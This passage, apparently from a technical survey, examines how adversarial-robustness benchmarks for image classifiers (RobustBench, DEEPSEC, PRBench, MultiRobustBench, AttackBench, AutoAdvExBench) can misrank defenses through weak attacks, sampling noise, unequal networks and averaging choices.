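This is its average accuracy over all attacks. After the competition, the organizers also computed each defense's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most. The table gives both (in %).

| Official rank | Average over attacks | Most damaging attack |
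|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 (best baseline) | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The defense with the best worst-case score finished 24th in the official ranking, and ranking by worst-case score reverses the order of the official top four. Averages were high partly because many of the attacks were weak, and each weak attack raises the average of nearly every defense. The averages also included targeted attacks, which fool models much less often than untargeted ones.

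The winning defense in 2017 was HGD, the image-cleaning network. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it withstood a plain transfer attack but not a newer one. Its low worst-case score in 2017 indicated this weakness better than its average score did.

Even the worst-case column overstates robustness, because it doesn't use the per-image scoring described earlier. The 53.6% for the 24th-placed defense is therefore only an upper bound on its robustness.

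DEEPSEC averaged its scores over different limits on the attacker as well as over different attacks, so they don't reflect how any real attacker would behave. As Carlini explains, a score of 60% means that an attacker picks a type of budget at random (l-infinity half of the time, l2 45% of the time, and otherwise a limit on the number of changed pixels), then picks one of the attacks for that budget at random, and fails 60% of the time.

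Carlini's critique also shows that a common environment can treat all defenses alike and still rank them incorrectly. DEEPSEC computed its attacks on undefended models and replayed them on the defended ones, although it described the test as white-box. Some of its attacks were also faulty. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, it reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, which takes one large gradient step, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model.

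DEEPSEC's versions of the defenses also had faults. For PGD adversarial training, DEEPSEC used a small network, mixed clean images into the training and stopped after 20 passes over the data instead of 83. It then ranked a weaker kind of adversarial training above PGD training, contrary to earlier results. A benchmark that rebuilds defenses from their papers can rank the ones that are hardest to rebuild too low. RobustBench avoids this by testing the trained parameters that the designers supply.

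### When a lead is too small to mean anything

RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet test images are a sample, and another 5,000 would give a slightly different score. If a model classifies a share p of N images correctly under attack, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

For p = 0.585 and N = 5,000, the standard error is about 0.70 percentage points. The range within two standard errors, which covers the true value about 95% of the time, is therefore 57.1% to 59.9%.

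Two models on the ImageNet leaderboard score 58.50% and 58.48%, a difference of one image. If each model were tested on its own random sample, the standard error of the difference would be 0.70 × √2 ≈ 0.99 points, about fifty times the actual gap.

That calculation is too pessimistic for a leaderboard, because both models face the same images. If an image is so ambiguous that both get it wrong, it lowers both scores and says nothing about which model is better. A paired comparison uses only the images on which the models differ. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the second gets right. Then

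difference = (b − c) ÷ N

standard error ≈ √(b + c) ÷ N

The approximation is good when the lead is small. The table shows how large a lead must be to exceed two standard errors.

| Images on which the models differ | Standard error (points) | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 20 images (0.4 points) |
| 500 | 0.45 | 45 images (0.9 points) |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 63 images (1.3 points) |
| Separate samples for each model | 0.99 | 99 images (2.0 points) |

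A lead of one image in any row doesn't show that one model is more robust. If the models differ on an odd number of images, one must lead by at least one image even if they are equally robust. The fair way to report 58.50% and 58.48% is as a tie.

A paired comparison requires the result for each image, which a table of percentages doesn't include. Evaluators could easily publish these results, since the test already produces them. Anyone can recompute them for the models that RobustBench offers for download.

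Attacks and training can also vary at random. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two single runs against the same model would therefore typically differ by almost ten points, so many of DEEPSEC's comparisons between attacks were probably noise. AutoAttack varies far less, by about 0.02 points between random seeds in the test described earlier.

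These calculations don't account for the bias from a weak attack. With a million test images, the standard error of RSE's 79.7% under NES would have been close to zero, but the figure would still have been 31 points too high.

### Unequal networks and training data

Because the models on RobustBench differ in size and training data, an evaluator who wants to compare methods has to train the same network with each of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, did this on a large scale, with 229 models and 13 training methods. These are their results (in %) for six forms of adversarial training, all on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10:

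| Method | Clean | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 82.26 | 54.83 | 46.94 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 54.41 | 48.41 |
| CLP | 81.47 | 54.12 | 49.05 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 54.09 | 48.99 |
| PGD training | 83.83 | 50.86 | 46.34 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 49.40 | 44.77 |

MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong, ranks first under PGD and fourth under AutoAttack. The top four methods are within 0.74 points of one another under PGD, so a small change could reorder them. CLP leads TRADES under AutoAttack by only 0.06 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.5 points for 10,000 images.

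All six methods score within 4.3 points of one another under AutoAttack, but on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard the 2024 record is almost 30 points above the 2018 model with PGD training. The leaderboard also includes newer methods, but much of that gap comes from the bigger networks and extra training images described earlier.

Giving every defense the same small network could be unfair to methods that need a larger one to work well. Mądry and colleagues, for example, found that their smallest networks learned nothing useful from PGD training. Testing each method at several network sizes would show whether the ranking changes with size.

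### A test that everyone knows

Designers can tune a defense to a public test without meaning to. If a team tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score, part of the defense's lead may come from chance or from a peculiarity of AutoAttack.

One way to check for overfitting is to change the attack and see whether one defense loses more than the others. In the PRBench results, MART loses 7.9 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while the other five methods lose between 4.5 and 6.0. MART may have been tuned to PGD, but mild gradient masking would have the same effect. In either case, its lead under PGD did not reflect greater robustness.

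Excluding a defense from a test avoids ranking it unfairly but leaves it unranked. RobustBench, for example, excludes randomized models. The results for RSE show the risk of simply including them, since a fixed attack that handles noise badly would put them at the top. The nine-defense study did include randomized models, and BaRT's uneven results there show how hard their scores are to interpret.

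### Other kinds of change to an image

A ranking for one kind of perturbation may not hold for another. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Besides attacks under the usual l-infinity and l2 limits, these included colour shifts, small pixel movements, elastic distortions and changes to the image's JPEG code.

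Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies would not be comparable. Dai and colleagues divide by the accuracy of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against exactly the attack in question:

score for one attack = 100 × accuracy of the model ÷ accuracy of the specialist

They then rank the models twice, once by the average of the 180 scores and once by the lowest. The highest average is 67.76. The highest of the lowest scores is 3.30, so every model falls below 4% accuracy under at least one attack, which is worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. The three best models by lowest score rank only fourth, fifth and sixth by average.

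The lowest score is a harsh measure because a single attack at a single strength determines it. But dividing by the specialist's accuracy makes it less arbitrary, since a low score means an ordinary small network could have learned to resist the attack. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. Even the best model for elastic distortions averaged only 38.48 on them.

Dai and colleagues also found that advice from l-infinity tests doesn't always hold across the 180 attacks. Of the four network sizes they trained, the two smaller generally scored higher on these attacks than the two larger. Adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the lowest score about the same.

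Talluri finds a similar weakness in ten models from RobustBench's l-infinity list. When the evaluator also allows l1 and l2 attacks (l1 limits the sum of all changes) and takes each model's worst result, accuracy falls by 23.5 points on average. It falls by 12.3 points when the evaluator takes the mean over the three limits instead. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but in the detailed results that gap is 11.2 points. The exact size of the drop means little, because it depends on how large an l1 change the evaluator considers equivalent to an l-infinity change of 8/255.

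PRBench studies random changes, which matter if the danger is a noisy camera rather than an attacker. It mainly measures the chance that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified when every colour value changes by a random amount within a limit. The table gives results (in %) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under limits of 0.03 and 0.12. The last two columns show these results multiplied by clean accuracy, so that they cover all test images.

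| Training | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, of those first correct | Noise 0.12, of those first correct | Noise 0.03, of all | Noise 0.12, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| With random noise | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 83.5 | 79.5 |

Training with random noise gives almost perfect results under small random noise but no robustness against AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides robustness to noise "for free", and by their measure it scores highest at both noise levels. When all images are counted, however, adversarial training comes last under small noise, because its clean accuracy is eleven points below that of ordinary training. It leads clearly only when the noise is strong. For images with only slight noise, the undefended network would be a better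 choice.

### Can adaptive attacks be standardized?

The hardest condition to meet is that attacks should be close to their best on every defense. Nobody knows what the best possible attack would achieve, but evaluators can compare an attack with the best result that anyone has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turned this idea into a measure called optimality:

1. Run every attack on a model with the same limit on computation, counting each pass through the network in either direction.
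2. For each image, record the smallest successful change that each attack finds.
3. Draw every attack's curve of accuracy against budget, and a best-known curve that uses the smallest change found by any attack on each image.
4. Compute how much of the best-known curve's drop in accuracy the attack achieves.

If ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and "area" the area under a curve up to ε₀, then

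optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − area of the attack) ÷ (ρ × ε₀ − area of the best-known curve)

An attack that never works scores 0, and one that matches the best-known result on every image scores 1. For example, if clean accuracy ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 16 steps, then ρ × ε₀ is 14.4. If the area is 5.4 under the best-known curve and 7.2 under the attack's curve, the attack's optimality is (14.4 − 7.2) ÷ (14.4 − 5.4) = 0.8. The attack's overall score is its average optimality over several models.

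*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) measured how much effectiveness attacks can lose when public libraries reimplement them. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each on optimality, or how close it came to the best-known results. Only a few came close. On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's version of APGD, a gradient attack used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored 26%. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Two teams that both report using APGD could therefore rank the same defenses very differently.

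Optimality could also be used to test whether a ranking treats defenses fairly. If a fixed attack has an optimality of 0.95 on one model and 0.50 on another, the second model's score is inflated, and the ranking favours it. However, optimality is measured against the best curve found so far, which may not be the best possible. AttackBench collects gradient-based attacks, so if a defense masks its gradients from all of them, a poor attack can look nearly optimal.

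Talluri's Auto-ART is meant to find such cases before the slow attacks begin. One of its checks measures how well a network separates the classes internally, in about a thirtieth of the time a full AutoAttack run takes. On ten RobustBench models, Talluri reports a rank agreement with AutoAttack of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order, but the scores in the paper give 0.87, with 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order. The three reversed pairs differ by at most 0.51 points under AutoAttack, so the quick check's ranking was very close to AutoAttack's.

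But all ten models were adversarially trained. An undefended network can also separate the classes well, and the experiment doesn't show whether the check would detect such a network's lack of robustness.

Another check in Auto-ART flags gradient masking when the average gradient is large. Models whose gradients are zero would pass this check, so it seems a poor fit for them, although Auto-ART also compares white-box with black-box results. The full set of checks detected masking in 92% of 12 setups known to have it. Talluri chose the threshold for the gradient check on the same 12 setups, so the 92% doesn't come from an independent test.

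Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own analysis. AI agents can now partly automate them by reading a defense's code and writing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents succeed. An earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the test set, which has 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a model's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

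| Attacker | Published defenses broken (%) | Course exercises broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best group of agents | 37 | 87 |

These scores date from July 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so current agents would probably break more defenses. But a score of 100% may be impossible, because under this rule a sound defense can survive even an excellent attack. For example, the adversarially trained model of Mądry's team has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, which is just over half its clean accuracy.

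A benchmark could test every defense with the same agent, given the same time and computing power. This would standardize the effort put into each attack rather than the attack itself, but the first results show how it could still be unfair. None of the agents in the earlier version broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old programming library, mostly because they kept calling functions that it doesn't have. A ranking based on those agents would have rewarded defenses for having outdated code.
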